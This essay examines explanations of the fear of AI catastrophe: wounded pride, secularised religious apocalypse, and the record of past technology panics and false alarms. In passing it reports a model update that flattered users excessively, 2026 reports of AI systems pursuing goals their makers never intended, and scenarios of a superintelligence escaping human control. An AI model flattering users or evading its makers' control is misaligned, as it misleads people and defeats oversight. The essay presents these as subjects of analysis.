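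Contact with AI may also lower people's opinion of one another. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports experiments in which people attributed something like a human mind to machines with social and emotional skills, and then judged real people, such as employees, to be less human. The effect was weaker when the machine had abilities that no human has, because people then contrasted it with humans instead of grouping them together. In *LLMorphism* (2026), Capraro suggests that some people may come to believe that their own minds work like language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. He predicts that such people would see workers as easier to replace and hold one another less responsible for their actions. If this hypothesis is right, some people would give up their belief in human uniqueness without resisting.

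### Thinking less of the machine

Belief in human uniqueness has a clearer effect on how people judge what AI makes. *Defending humankind* describes four experiments with 1,708 people, who liked the same artwork less, found it less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled as made by AI. The bias was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, reports a similar, persistent bias against AI-generated poems and stories.

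People who feel that a machine threatens human uniqueness may respond by thinking less of its abilities. Turing called this reaction "Heads in the Sand". It should make them less afraid of a catastrophe, because a machine that cannot really create seems unlikely to outwit anyone.

### Automation and religious belief

Machines might weaken religion by casting doubt on human uniqueness, which many people attribute to the soul. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) looked for a link between automation and religious decline, and proposed a more practical reason for it. People pray for health, money and good harvests as well as for meaning, so religion becomes less useful if AI and robots seem able to solve such problems.

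Between 2006 and 2019, the share of people who called religion an important part of their daily lives fell by about 3 per cent a decade in countries with many industrial robots and hardly changed in those with few. This pattern, found across 68 countries, remained after the researchers controlled for wealth, population, mobile phones and access to electricity. Among 110 American metropolitan areas, religion also declined faster where the number of robots was growing quickly.

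The data on individuals come mainly from a survey that followed 69,021 New Zealanders over eleven years. The researchers estimated each person's exposure to AI from how important programming was in their job. For people one standard deviation above average on this measure, the odds of believing in God were about 45 per cent lower. When the researchers compared people with themselves at different times, the link remained but was very small, with an odds ratio of 0.98, where 1 means no change. They also followed 238 employees, most of them Muslim, at an Indonesian food manufacturer for three weeks. Those who worked with AI more often reported less religious feeling and activity a week later, even after allowing for how religious they were at the start.

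These findings don't show that automation caused the decline. Japan, Germany and South Korea have many robots, but they also differ from countries with few robots in many other ways. Someone's education or friends might lead them to take up programming and later to leave their church. The measures are also indirect. Welding robots don't provide things people pray for, such as healing or rain, and Jackson and colleagues suspect that assembly-line machinery does little to convince people that automation can transform their lives. Most of the programmers in the New Zealand survey probably did not work on AI.

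In an experiment by Jackson and colleagues, 1,371 people read about three advances in either AI or other science. On a seven-point scale, those who read about AI agreed 0.71 points less that the reading had strengthened their religious conviction or made them feel closer to God. But the science readings included an explanation of photosynthesis, which some believers might take as evidence of God's design. The experiment had no comparison group that read about neither subject, so the difference could mean that reading about AI weakened faith or that reading about photosynthesis strengthened it.

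Jackson and colleagues measured whether people believe in God and value religion, whereas Leung's philosophical thesis, that AI secularises thinking, concerns what people take thinking to be. A devout engineer may regard all reasoning as computation, and an atheist may think that contemplation is beyond any machine. Automation could therefore cause a decline in religion without a change in people's idea of thought, or the reverse.

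The experiment's results fit poorly with Weber's idea of disenchantment, because disenchanted people assume that every machine has a natural explanation. Participants associated AI less than other science with the laws of nature, and people who think AI goes beyond nature have found a new source of wonder in it. This difference between AI and other science statistically accounted for the effect on religious conviction.

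The proposed mechanism does not involve a blow to human pride either. In a supplementary study, 76 business executives became more convinced that technology gives humans "superhuman" abilities after attending a day-long seminar on AI. But religious people were less favourable to automation than non-religious people, even after the researchers allowed for attitudes to science. Jackson and colleagues suggest that religious people may feel more threatened by automation, but also that people who like automation may become less religious.

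### Philosophical vertigo

The "ontological shock" that Pollak and colleagues describe is part of a broader condition they call philosophical vertigo. People with it lose confidence in the standards they use to decide what has a mind, what is real and whom to believe. They may also feel that enormous changes are about to happen, which makes everything seem urgent. Pollak and colleagues distinguish this condition from a moral panic because it unsettles how people judge claims rather than their opinion of a particular threat.

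They propose two routes to this confusion. People who never use a chatbot can pick it up from advertising, warnings about faked videos, and news stories such as those in 2026 about the biologist Richard Dawkins concluding that AI was conscious. For people who do use chatbots, long conversations may change how they form beliefs. Each route could strengthen the other. For example, someone who has heard respected people debate whether chatbots are conscious may be more willing to believe that they are after a surprising exchange with one.

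Pollak and colleagues propose the idea of philosophical vertigo without offering new data. They rely on clinical reports of delusions encouraged by chatbots, online communities devoted to a supposed digital awakening, and polls in which about 10 per cent of adults said AI was already conscious. Some members of these communities trace their change of outlook to the spring of 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users excessively, but nobody has counted how many people this affected. The theory is also hard to test, because Pollak and colleagues treat both confusion and confident opinions about AI as possible symptoms.

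Vertigo is also not always frightening. Someone who is delighted to believe that a chatbot has awakened has given up the idea that humans are unique, yet shows no sign of wounded pride. Pollak and colleagues recommend that people hold their beliefs firmly enough to act on them while being clear about what would change their minds. They doubt that explaining the technology will be enough, since people respond socially to computers even when they know they are dealing with machines.

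### Is fear of catastrophe wounded pride?

Some writers explain fear of an AI catastrophe as a fear about ourselves. *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Tlili, 2025) applies a theory from literary studies that monsters embody what a society fears in itself. It interprets the fear of losing control of AI as anxiety about human autonomy and agency. But people would lose their autonomy if they lost control of a more capable machine, so this interpretation only restates the original fear.

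The beliefs of people who fear an AI catastrophe fit badly with a more specific version of the explanation, that people exaggerate the danger because AI hurts their pride in being the only intelligent species. The warnings of Turing and I. J. Good depend on the premise that a machine could do the reasoning, planning and inventing that people do. Anyone who believes that only humans can really think has a reason to reject that premise.

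Belief in human uniqueness has made several prominent sceptics calmer about machines. Arthur Samuel dismissed Wiener's warnings, arguing that a machine has no will. In 2014 John Searle argued that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives, so there was no need to fear that superintelligent ones would set out to kill people. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, is based on the claim that the human mind is too complex to model mathematically.

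However, people can believe that humans are unique in the ways that matter most and still fear losing control of AI. To escape human control, a machine needs only the ability to plan and act effectively, which it could have without a soul, feelings or any understanding. Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner without having a mind. Pope Leo XIV denies that machines have experiences, yet he compares the need to control AI with the need for nuclear disarmament. People who think minds are machines can also be optimistic. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, expects machines to surpass human intelligence but expects people to keep control of them.

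Giving up a belief can also hurt. A mathematician who accepts that AI proves theorems better than any person may grieve over it, and that grief might affect their view of everything else AI could do. So the argument cannot rule out wounded pride as a motive in particular people, but it does count against pride as a general explanation. If pride were the general explanation, we would expect the most fear among those who most firmly believe that humans are unique.

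Nobody seems to have tested that expectation by surveying the same people about both human uniqueness and catastrophe. The nearest evidence comes from *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a survey of Americans in which 47.9 per cent agreed in 2023 that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Respondents were more concerned about sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel, than about AI in general. This could be because a sentient machine is more like a human, but people may also imagine that it would have purposes of its own, or worry about how humans would treat it.

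Experts' views of AI risk also seem to depend on what they think AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that they fell broadly into two groups, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. The second group was more concerned about safety. One would expect the opposite if fear came mainly from refusing to see machines as anything like minds, but the finding is partly circular, because believing that AI may be uncontrollable is already most of the concern about safety.

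A better survey would ask people how special they think humans are, how capable they expect AI to become, and how likely they think a catastrophe is. It would compare people who expect equally capable machines, because belief in human uniqueness may lower fear by lowering those expectations. Researchers could also describe the same AI abilities in more or less human terms. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) offers a way to do this, by changing phrases such as "AI is crafting content" to "AI is being used to produce content". If the more human description frightened believers in uniqueness much more than it frightened other people, wounded pride would be a good explanation for at least part of their fear.

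## Is the fear of AI catastrophe a secular form of religious apocalypse?

Other critics trace the fear of an AI catastrophe to religion rather than to wounded pride. They think people who have stopped believing in the Last Judgment still expect one and have put a machine in God's place. This would be secularisation in the sense that a religious idea takes a worldly form. Critics make the same charge against people who expect AI to bring paradise.

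### The case for a resemblance

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) finds six stages in prophecies that the world will end violently and a perfect one will follow, and matches each stage to something people say about AI.

| Stage | In religious prophecy | In talk about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | The world is corrupt | Human bodies and minds are flawed |
| Prophecy | A warning calls people to prepare | AI will free people from their mortal bodies |
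| Tribulation | Famine, war and collapse | Lost jobs and social upheaval |
| Existential risk | Good and evil meet in a last struggle | A misaligned superintelligence could end humanity |
| Intervention | A divine figure saves humanity | Researchers solve the alignment problem |
| Utopia | A heavenly kingdom | Abundance and endless digital life |

Thelot also compares the Antichrist, who misleads humanity while gathering power, to a superintelligence that seems harmless until it is strong enough to take control.

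Like believers in the apocalypse, many writers on AI also await a moment after which nothing will be the same, which they call the singularity. In both cases a small group thinks it understands what is coming and urges everyone else to act. The AI itself can also resemble God. Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, points to late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham, who refused to limit God's power to what humans could anticipate. They distinguished the orderly way God has acted from the far wider range of ways God could act. Moynihan sees a similar distinction in current talk of aligned and unaligned superintelligence.

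According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), the philosopher Émile P. Torres left the evangelical Christianity of their childhood and took up transhumanism, which filled "a religion-shaped hole". Torres later left transhumanism too, and now compares the singularity to the Rapture, when some Christians expect Christ to take the faithful up to heaven. Torres also compares freezing dead bodies to resurrection.

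The charge can also be used for political ends. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, and police arrested a man who had written about his fear of extinction by AI. The same day the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop quickly, blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult". Most people who warn about AI condemned the attack, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that "only law can prevent extinction".

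### Apocalyptic AI

The religion scholar Robert Geraci compared the predictions of AI's enthusiasts to religious visions of apocalypse in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He studied popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that people would copy their minds into machines and live for ever.

*Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) breaks this belief into four parts, each with an ancient counterpart. Jewish and Christian writers under Greek and Roman rule divided the world into good and evil, while Moravec and Kurzweil divide it into mind and body. The ancient writers felt alienated because evil seemed to be winning, and the modern ones because brains learn slowly and bodies die. The ancient writers expected God to replace the corrupt world with a perfect kingdom, while the modern ones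 expect machines to fill the universe with thought. Finally, the ancient writers expected the saved to receive glorified bodies, and the modern ones expect people to upload their minds.

Geraci's account fits hopes for AI much better than fears of it, because none of these four beliefs is a fear that machines will kill everyone. Turing and I. J. Good could warn about AI without despising the body or hoping to upload minds.

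Geraci also surveyed robotics enthusiasts to try to find out how far the hopes had spread. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) reports that 30 per cent of them had read at least one such book, though he recruited them partly through a hobby website. He contrasts the West with Japan, where Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories introduced robots. In Shinto, manufactured objects can be sacred, just as trees and rivers can. Geraci concludes that a society's religious background affects how it receives a technology. He does not ask whether Moravec and Kurzweil are right, because he thinks their ideas shape public debate "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions".

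The sociologist Stef Aupers heard similar hopes when he interviewed about 40 people in Silicon Valley in the early 2000s. In The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past*, he recalls a programmer telling him, "I will become a god!" A software designer expected AI systems to become too complex to understand, so people would bargain with them as their ancestors had with spirits. Aupers admits that the evidence for a new religion of AI is largely anecdotal.

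The anthropologist Beth Singler studied both hope and despair in an essay for the symposium that Geraci and Robinson introduced. Her example of hope was a two-day conference at a British university, where about 60 people, mostly young men, discussed how technology might improve humanity. One speaker wanted to phase out suffering. Singler remarked that the group's search for the ultimate ground of goodness sounded like talk about God, and members strongly denied it.

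Her despairing case came from LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded for people who want to reason better. In 2010 a member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. It might even punish the dead, by recreating their minds. The idea distressed some readers, and Yudkowsky banned discussion of it. Members themselves compared it to hell and to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they have so much to lose if he exists and they don't believe.

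Singler thinks that anxiety lies behind both the hope and the despair, and that people feel this anxiety when they perceive a mind where they do not expect one. Roko's idea is strikingly similar to damnation, but it does not represent what most people who warn about AI believe. They usually warn against building the machine that Roko gave people a reason to build.

### Sects of one faith

Torres argues that AI's enthusiasts and those who fear it share a secular religion. In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements. They include transhumanism; effective altruism, whose members try to work out how to do the most good; and longtermism, which makes the far future a moral priority. Torres calls the quarrel between "doomers" and "accelerationists" a "clash of eschatologies", or beliefs about humanity's final fate. Greg Epstein,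 a humanist chaplain at Harvard, likens the two sides to denominations.

Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist movement around LessWrong, told Religion News Service that this overlooks an important disagreement. Andreessen expects AI to change the world the way the internet did, while many people in AI safety think it could kill everyone or make everyone immortal. Brennan accepts that the camps have much in common, and remarks that Lutherans most hate other kinds of Lutherans. The philosopher Seth Lazar is harsher: he calls the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and thinks it ignores many other strands in the history of AI.

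Torres may be right that the two camps are related. But if "secular religion" describes those who expect paradise and those who expect extinction equally well, the label does not help to decide which camp is right, or whether both are wrong.

Suzanne van Geuns, who also studies religion, uses the term differently in *Beginning the intelligence age* (The Immanent Frame, 2026). The essay calls "secular religion" "not a gotcha but a guidepost", a sign of where people have placed their hopes for a better future. It examines manifestos by Altman, Andreessen and Dario Amodei, who all describe a new age in which AI takes humanity towards its destiny. It also criticises Torres and Gebru for trying to discredit these movements by tracing them to eugenics. Early twentieth-century scientists widely accepted eugenics, so a historical link to it is too common to discredit an idea.

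J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen argue in The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention* that talk of a barely controllable "robot God" draws attention away from the growing power of AI companies. That may well be true, but AI itself could still be dangerous.

### Löwith and Blumenberg

People argued about whether modern thinkers took their ideas from religion long before the debate about AI. In 1922 the German jurist Carl Schmitt wrote that all the significant concepts of the modern theory of the state "are secularized theological concepts" (quoted in Ali 2024, *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology*). In his example, the all-powerful God had become the all-powerful lawgiver.

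Karl Löwith, in *Meaning in History* (1949), made a similar claim about progress. Ancient Greek and Roman thinkers mostly saw history as a cycle in which cities and peoples grew, matured and declined. Jews and Christians introduced a single history that began with creation and was heading for a final judgment. Löwith argued that philosophers from Voltaire to Marx kept the direction and the happy ending but removed God. He thought the result was confused, because the modern mind "sees with one eye of faith and the other of reason". If he was right, the belief in progress had no basis once God was removed.

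In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1983; German original 1966), Hans Blumenberg denied that the belief in progress was a secular form of belief in the Last Judgment. As his translator Robert Wallace explains, Blumenberg argued that people make progress through their own work within history, whereas in the Last Judgment God ends history from outside. For most of the Christian era, believers also feared the end of the world more than they hoped for it, which discouraged them from trying to build a better one. It is hard to see how that attitude could have turned into a belief in progress.

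Blumenberg proposed another origin for the idea of progress. In the seventeenth century, scientists stopped treating Aristotle as a fixed authority and came to see knowledge as something many people could extend over generations by following a method. Writers and artists stopped treating ancient works as permanent models of perfection. People later extended the idea to technology and society, and finally to history as a whole.

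Religion came in at the last extension. Christianity had taught Europeans to expect an answer to the question of where all history is going, and they kept asking it after they stopped accepting the Christian answer. They then used the modest idea of progress to fill the place of the old doctrine, which Blumenberg called "reoccupation." In his view, the idea was legitimate, but people expected too much of it. A defender of Löwith can reply that this describes how the belief arose but doesn't explain its form, since the assumption that history has a goal is still Christian.

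Kurzweil's forecasts illustrate Blumenberg's point. For decades, engineers fitted roughly twice as many transistors onto a chip every two years, which anyone could check by counting. Kurzweil extended this trend into a law of history and predicted that the universe would eventually "wake up". The trend in transistor counts does not come from religion, but it cannot support a claim about the destiny of the universe.

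### Apocalypse and extinction

Moynihan, who has worked at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, argues that human extinction is a modern idea and very different from apocalypse. An apocalypse completes the moral order by punishing the wicked, rewarding the faithful and showing everyone what their suffering was for. Extinction ends that order, because the only creatures known to care about right and wrong disappear while the physical universe carries on. If AI killed everyone, a researcher who had taken every precaution would die alongside one who had taken none, and nobody would be left to judge either of them.

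Geraci makes a similar distinction in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*. He writes that Hollywood's "apocalyptic" films are only eschatological, because they show the end of the world but not the better one that apocalyptic believers expect to follow.

This distinction exposes a weakness in Thelot's six stages. The promises of escape from the body and a final paradise come mainly from AI enthusiasts, while the threat of extinction comes mainly from people who want to slow or stop AI development. Thelot combines them into one story in which the cataclysm is "necessary for the arrival of paradise". Yudkowsky thinks the cataclysm is unnecessary and would lead to nothing, so he wants laws to prevent it.

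A few people do believe something like the full apocalyptic story. The Jesuit Teilhard de Chardin thought that the perfection of intelligence would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". According to an early website of the accelerationist movement, its members had no particular affinity for biological humans. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* quotes Elon Musk's remark that humanity increasingly looks like a "biological bootloader for digital superintelligence" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one). People who welcome such a future see a purpose in the end of humanity, so their view is much closer to apocalypse than Yudkowsky's is.

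The distinction between religious apocalypse and AI catastrophe is not perfectly sharp, however. Russell Johnson, in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, notes that religious prophets and people who warn about AI both tend to make their warnings conditional. Disaster will come unless people repent, or unless they align the machines. Many who fear extinction also hope for something close to paradise if humanity avoids it. Some want to fill the universe with conscious life, and Moynihan sees in this an old belief that the best possible creation is a full one. Earlier theists assumed that God had already filled the cosmos with life. Astronomers have found no sign of other minds, so the theists' successors see filling it as a task for humans.

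Moynihan therefore concedes that religious expectations can still distort how people talk about extinction. Questions about the ultimate fate of morality tempt people to stretch sensible ideas to meet needs that religion created, and he suspects he did this himself at the end of his 2020 book on the history of the idea of extinction. He also cites Bertrand Russell, a firm atheist who wrote with great self-pity about the eventual death of the universe. Moynihan thinks people can feel cheated of eternity only if part of them still believes they were owed it. He still considers the danger from AI very real.

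### The genealogical argument

A genealogical argument tries to discredit a belief by showing where it came from. Applied to AI, it has three steps:

1. The fear of an AI catastrophe descends from belief in a religious apocalypse.
2. People held that older belief for reasons that had nothing to do with whether it was true.
3. So the fear of an AI catastrophe is unjustified.

Thelot comes close to this argument, concluding from the similarities that the warnings mainly reveal very old fears, so policymakers can give them less weight. Critics propose other origins besides religion. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, also includes speakers who attribute the fear to fiction and culture, or to men's anxiety about their status.

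The first step requires the fear of AI catastrophe to have descended from religious beliefs about the apocalypse, and resemblance is weak evidence of descent. Almost any warning about a great danger that people could avert will have a flawed present, a prophet, a crisis and a rescue. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue, a team of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last moment, fits this pattern even though the plan is based on astronomy. Asteroids do hit the earth, and in a 2022 test NASA changed one's orbit by deliberately crashing a spacecraft into it.

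Many religious people would reject the second step because they believe their tradition's account of the end is true. Even an unbeliever can object that the ancient writers were responding to real conditions, since Jewish apocalyptic texts, according to Geraci, arose from the experience of foreign rule. The writers may have been right about their oppression even if they were wrong about how it would end.

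The argument fails most clearly between the second step and the third, because a belief with a bad origin can still have good support. When the Belgian physicist Georges Lemaître proposed around 1930 that the universe had expanded from a tiny beginning, some scientists distrusted the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis and Lemaître was a Catholic priest. In 1965 astronomers reported finding faint radiation left over from the universe's hot early state, which supported the theory. This evidence would have been just as good if Lemaître had taken the idea from scripture. Similarly, Soddy borrowed the word "transmutation" from the alchemists, but his claim that it occurred rested on measurements he and Rutherford had made.

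The fear that an AI system will pursue a goal in ways its makers never intended may remind people of a deceitful Antichrist or a servant who rebels against his master. But Wiener derived it from the behaviour of a checkers program and the speed of computers, and in 2026 several AI companies reported systems that behaved this way. Someone who had never heard of the Book of Revelation could read those reports and worry. The way to answer the fear is to test how often the systems do this, under what conditions, and whether their makers can stop them.

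Anyone who rejects the fear of AI because of its religious origins would also have to reject the reassurance that new technologies always work out in the end. Many people who say this rely on some version of the belief that history is moving towards a better state, which Löwith criticized and traced to faith in providence.

The genealogical argument still has some force when a belief goes beyond the evidence for it. People who find a particular kind of story attractive may believe more of it than they have reason to. A belief's ancestry can suggest where to look for this, though it cannot show that it has happened. In AI debates, people are most likely to go beyond the evidence in how confident they are, when they expect a catastrophe and how complete they expect it to be.

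Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title states a certainty about a machine that nobody has built. If the conclusion depended on five separate claims, someone who was 90 per cent sure of each, given the ones before it, should be only about 59 per cent sure of all five. Such claims might include that the machine would have goals of its own and that nobody could correct them in time. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that there are many routes to disaster, so blocking one would leave others open. That is a fair reply, but they would then need to show that the routes are independent. A reader who thinks they have not shown this should lower the estimate, though not necessarily to a comfortable level, since Rabi did not consider even 10 per cent remote when discussing an atomic bomb.

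Distrusting forecasts because they sound religious can mislead people about dates as easily as believing them can. In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. In 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for electrical engineers, asked a group of experts about such claims. According to Geraci, most of them thought a computer could in principle equal the brain, but nearly all of these thought this was centuries away at the earliest. By late 2026, when AI could prove theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, Kurzweil's timetable looked much better than theirs. Even so, he had no good grounds for naming a single year four decades ahead, because a trend in computing power does not show how much of it a mind needs or how soon somebody will find out how to use it.

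The most obviously religious excess is the expectation that AI will settle everything. Moynihan finds it among people who think an aligned superintelligence would bring history to a final, perfect state, and who therefore want to fix its values permanently and without delay. He replies that people have always revised their values and would want to keep doing so, and that some good things cannot be combined, even by a superintelligence. The assumption that AI must bring either extinction or paradise reflects the same expectation. AI might instead make a few countries or companies very powerful, cause a disaster that most people survive, or cure many diseases while people still disagree about who should pay for treatment. Arguments such as Good's intelligence explosion offer reasons to expect an extreme outcome, but people who expect one have to rely on such arguments, because the evidence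 about present systems does not rule out the outcomes in between.

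## Do past false alarms show that fears about AI are mistaken?

An idea's religious history is a poor guide to whether it is true, but a record of failed predictions looks more relevant. If people have repeatedly expected disaster from new technologies and nearly always been wrong, it seems sensible to expect that they are wrong about AI too.

### The argument from past false alarms

*Fears of evil innovations are as wrong as they’ve always been*, an opinion column in the London business newspaper City AM, presents the boldest version of this argument. Its examples begin in the sixteenth century, when Parliament banned gig mills (machines for finishing cloth) and the hosiers' guild drove William Lee out of Britain for inventing a better knitting frame. Later examples include the Luddites, worries that electronic trading would destroy jobs in the City of London, and the idea that the internet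 would divide society into haves and have-nots. The column concludes that the fear of mass unemployment or other widespread hardship "has never once proved correct", and that people who insist this time is different are flattering themselves.

That claim is too strong. Handloom weavers suffered widespread hardship, and about a quarter of the world's people still do not use the internet. Joel Mokyr and his co-authors are more careful in a summary of their work for LSE. They describe "largely failed predictions" of calamity, but call the costs to displaced workers "real and far from negligible".

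*Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) tries to explain why these alarms recur. Adam Thierer, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute in Virginia, used "technopanic" to mean an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology, especially when young people use it. In his account, several groups keep a panic going without needing to plan it. Campaigners and some researchers warn of a danger, journalists report the most alarming results because they attract readers, politicians want to be seen to care, and funding goes to research on problems rather than to studies that might find none.

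One of Thierer's examples is Gmail, which Google launched in 2004. Google funded the service by matching advertisements to keywords in people's messages, and privacy campaigners tried to stop this. By mid-2012 about 425 million people were using Gmail, and Thierer was glad that lawmakers had not acted on the campaigners' fears. Gmail's popularity shows that people accepted the advertising in exchange for the service, but it doesn't show that the worry about privacy was groundless. In 2017 Google itself stopped scanning messages to choose advertisements.

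Thierer accepted that new technologies carry risks, but he thought people should deal with them by experimenting, learning and adapting, and that governments should not make inventors prove their products safe in advance. That is good advice when people can recover from a mistake, as they usually can with an email service, but it is much less helpful when a mistake might kill everyone.

In *Why AI will save the world*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) applied the argument to AI, writing that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, "has sparked a moral panic". He conceded that "many new technologies have led to bad outcomes", so a panic does not prove that there is nothing to worry about. To dismiss the idea that AI might kill everyone, he also needed to assume that people own and control AI "like any other technology", which those who warn of a catastrophe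 doubt.

Newer versions of this argument come from different political directions. The law article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the future needs protection "from the threat of law", and cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on lawmakers' tendency to legislate out of fear. Luccioni and LaCroix, severe critics of the AI industry, also think the alarm is exaggerated. They mention research suggesting that early fears that AI companions would isolate their users were often overstated, and they worry that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing.

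### Why alarms about new media repeat

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, begins *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) with Preston because many parents today would be delighted if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio play. Orben found similar worries about novels in the eighteenth century and later about comic books, television, video games and social media.

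She describes a cycle with four stages, named after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder uphill for ever.

1. A new technology takes up more and more of children's time, and adults connect it with some trend that already troubles them, such as teenage crime or depression.
2. Politicians gain credit by showing concern, and ask scientists to find the answer.
3. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no general theory that would let them apply what earlier researchers learned about radio or television. They ask whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole. Only later do they ask which children it affects, through what content, and whether unhappy children simply use it more.
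4. Before they have finished, another technology arrives and the worry moves to that.

ITIF's *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a podcast from a Washington think tank, presents this history as the work of "generations of fear mongers". Orben, however, thought that somebody would eventually invent a technology that really was harmful, even if none existed yet, and she wanted researchers to be able to recognise it quickly.

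Her account also weakens the argument from false alarms. In the cases she describes, people stopped worrying because something newer came along, not because research had reassured them, so the end of the worry does not show that it was mistaken. Nobody knows precisely how radio dramas affected nervous children in 1941, and hardly anyone is now trying to find out, but most lists of past panics still count such cases as false alarms.

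The cycle also concerns media and children's well-being. It gives a good reason to be sceptical of claims that chatbots are ruining a generation, but it has much less bearing on an engineer's claim that a particular system may not obey its operators. Similarly, a history of worries about comic books would not have helped anyone in 1942 work out whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

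### The case of coffee

One version of the argument that circulated on social media in 2024 was that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be fine, and so AI will be fine too. The usual reply is that people have also feared things that turned out to be terrible, and the coffee example gives no reason to think AI is more like coffee than like those things.

The coffee example seems to prove little. It shows that a warning can be false, which almost nobody denies. It may be meant to remind people of many other false alarms, but people can just as easily recall dangers that they took too lightly, such as tobacco and the painkiller OxyContin. The reminder helps the argument only if false alarms are more common than neglected warnings, and nobody who tells the coffee story has counted either.

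How the example was chosen also matters. If one warning picked at random from a complete list of past warnings proved false, that would be slight evidence that warnings are usually false. But if someone went looking for a false warning, finding one is no evidence of this, because the search would have succeeded whether 5 per cent or 95 per cent of warnings were false.

People who fear AI make the same mistake of generalizing from one example when they cite Rutherford, who called atomic power "moonshine" the day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Experts have wrongly called some things impossible, but they have been right about others, such as perpetual-motion machines.

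Even the alarm about coffee was partly reasonable. Rulers worried less about the drink than about what people said while drinking it. Charles II of England tried to close the coffee houses in 1675 because he thought people spread sedition in them, but he gave up within days. In July 1789 Camille Desmoulins called a crowd to arms outside a Paris café, two days before the fall of the Bastille.

A better form of the argument uses Thierer and Orben's explanations instead of a single story. If journalists, politicians and campaigners would raise an alarm about any important new technology, dangerous or not, their alarm about AI is very weak evidence of danger. This is correct, and a good reason not to be impressed by headlines, but it doesn't change any of the other evidence about AI.

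### Counting the false alarms

The most thorough attempt to count false alarms concerns health and the environment. Critics of regulation often claim that the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities should act against a serious danger before they have proof of it, leads governments to fight dangers that do not exist. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) investigated how often this had happened. Two of them described the results again in a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency.

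Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, count a case as a false alarm only if authorities suspected a risk and took measures against it, and later evidence showed with high confidence that the risk did not exist. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms. They compared each one with the conclusions of bodies such as the World Health Organization and found that only four met the definition.

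| What they concluded | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Ozone loss; second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones; genetically modified organisms |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer; the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power; hair dyes |
| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
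| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin; the swine flu of 1976; food irradiation; a maize disease |

Most of the 88 cases came from a few books by people who thought society worried too much, so the result is strong evidence about those books. If these critics' best examples include ozone loss, asbestos in schools and global warming, any list of false alarms is worth checking before relying on it.

Hansen and Tickner started from warnings that critics had picked out as mistaken, so their review cannot show what share of all warnings are false. The review's definition of a false alarm also keeps the number low. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and it frightened many parents into leaving their children unvaccinated, but it does not count because no government restricted the vaccine. A badly exaggerated alarm can also count as a real risk. Acid rain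 does because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although most American forests were not known to have suffered.

Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and some of their decisions are open to challenge. They list the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, which many food scientists would dispute. They defend American caution about nuclear power by citing cost and waste, but leave out the deaths from the coal that utilities burned instead. Later research has also settled some of the doubtful cases. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

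If all 32 unsettled cases and all 11 unregulated ones were really false alarms, the list would contain 47 false alarms out of 88 cases, or 53 per cent. Critics compiled the list to show how often alarms are false, yet even this generous count is far from "never once proved correct". However, none of the 88 cases was a warning about human extinction, and most concern a single chemical, product or disease, so the proportion of false alarms may be quite different for AI.

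### Warnings that came true

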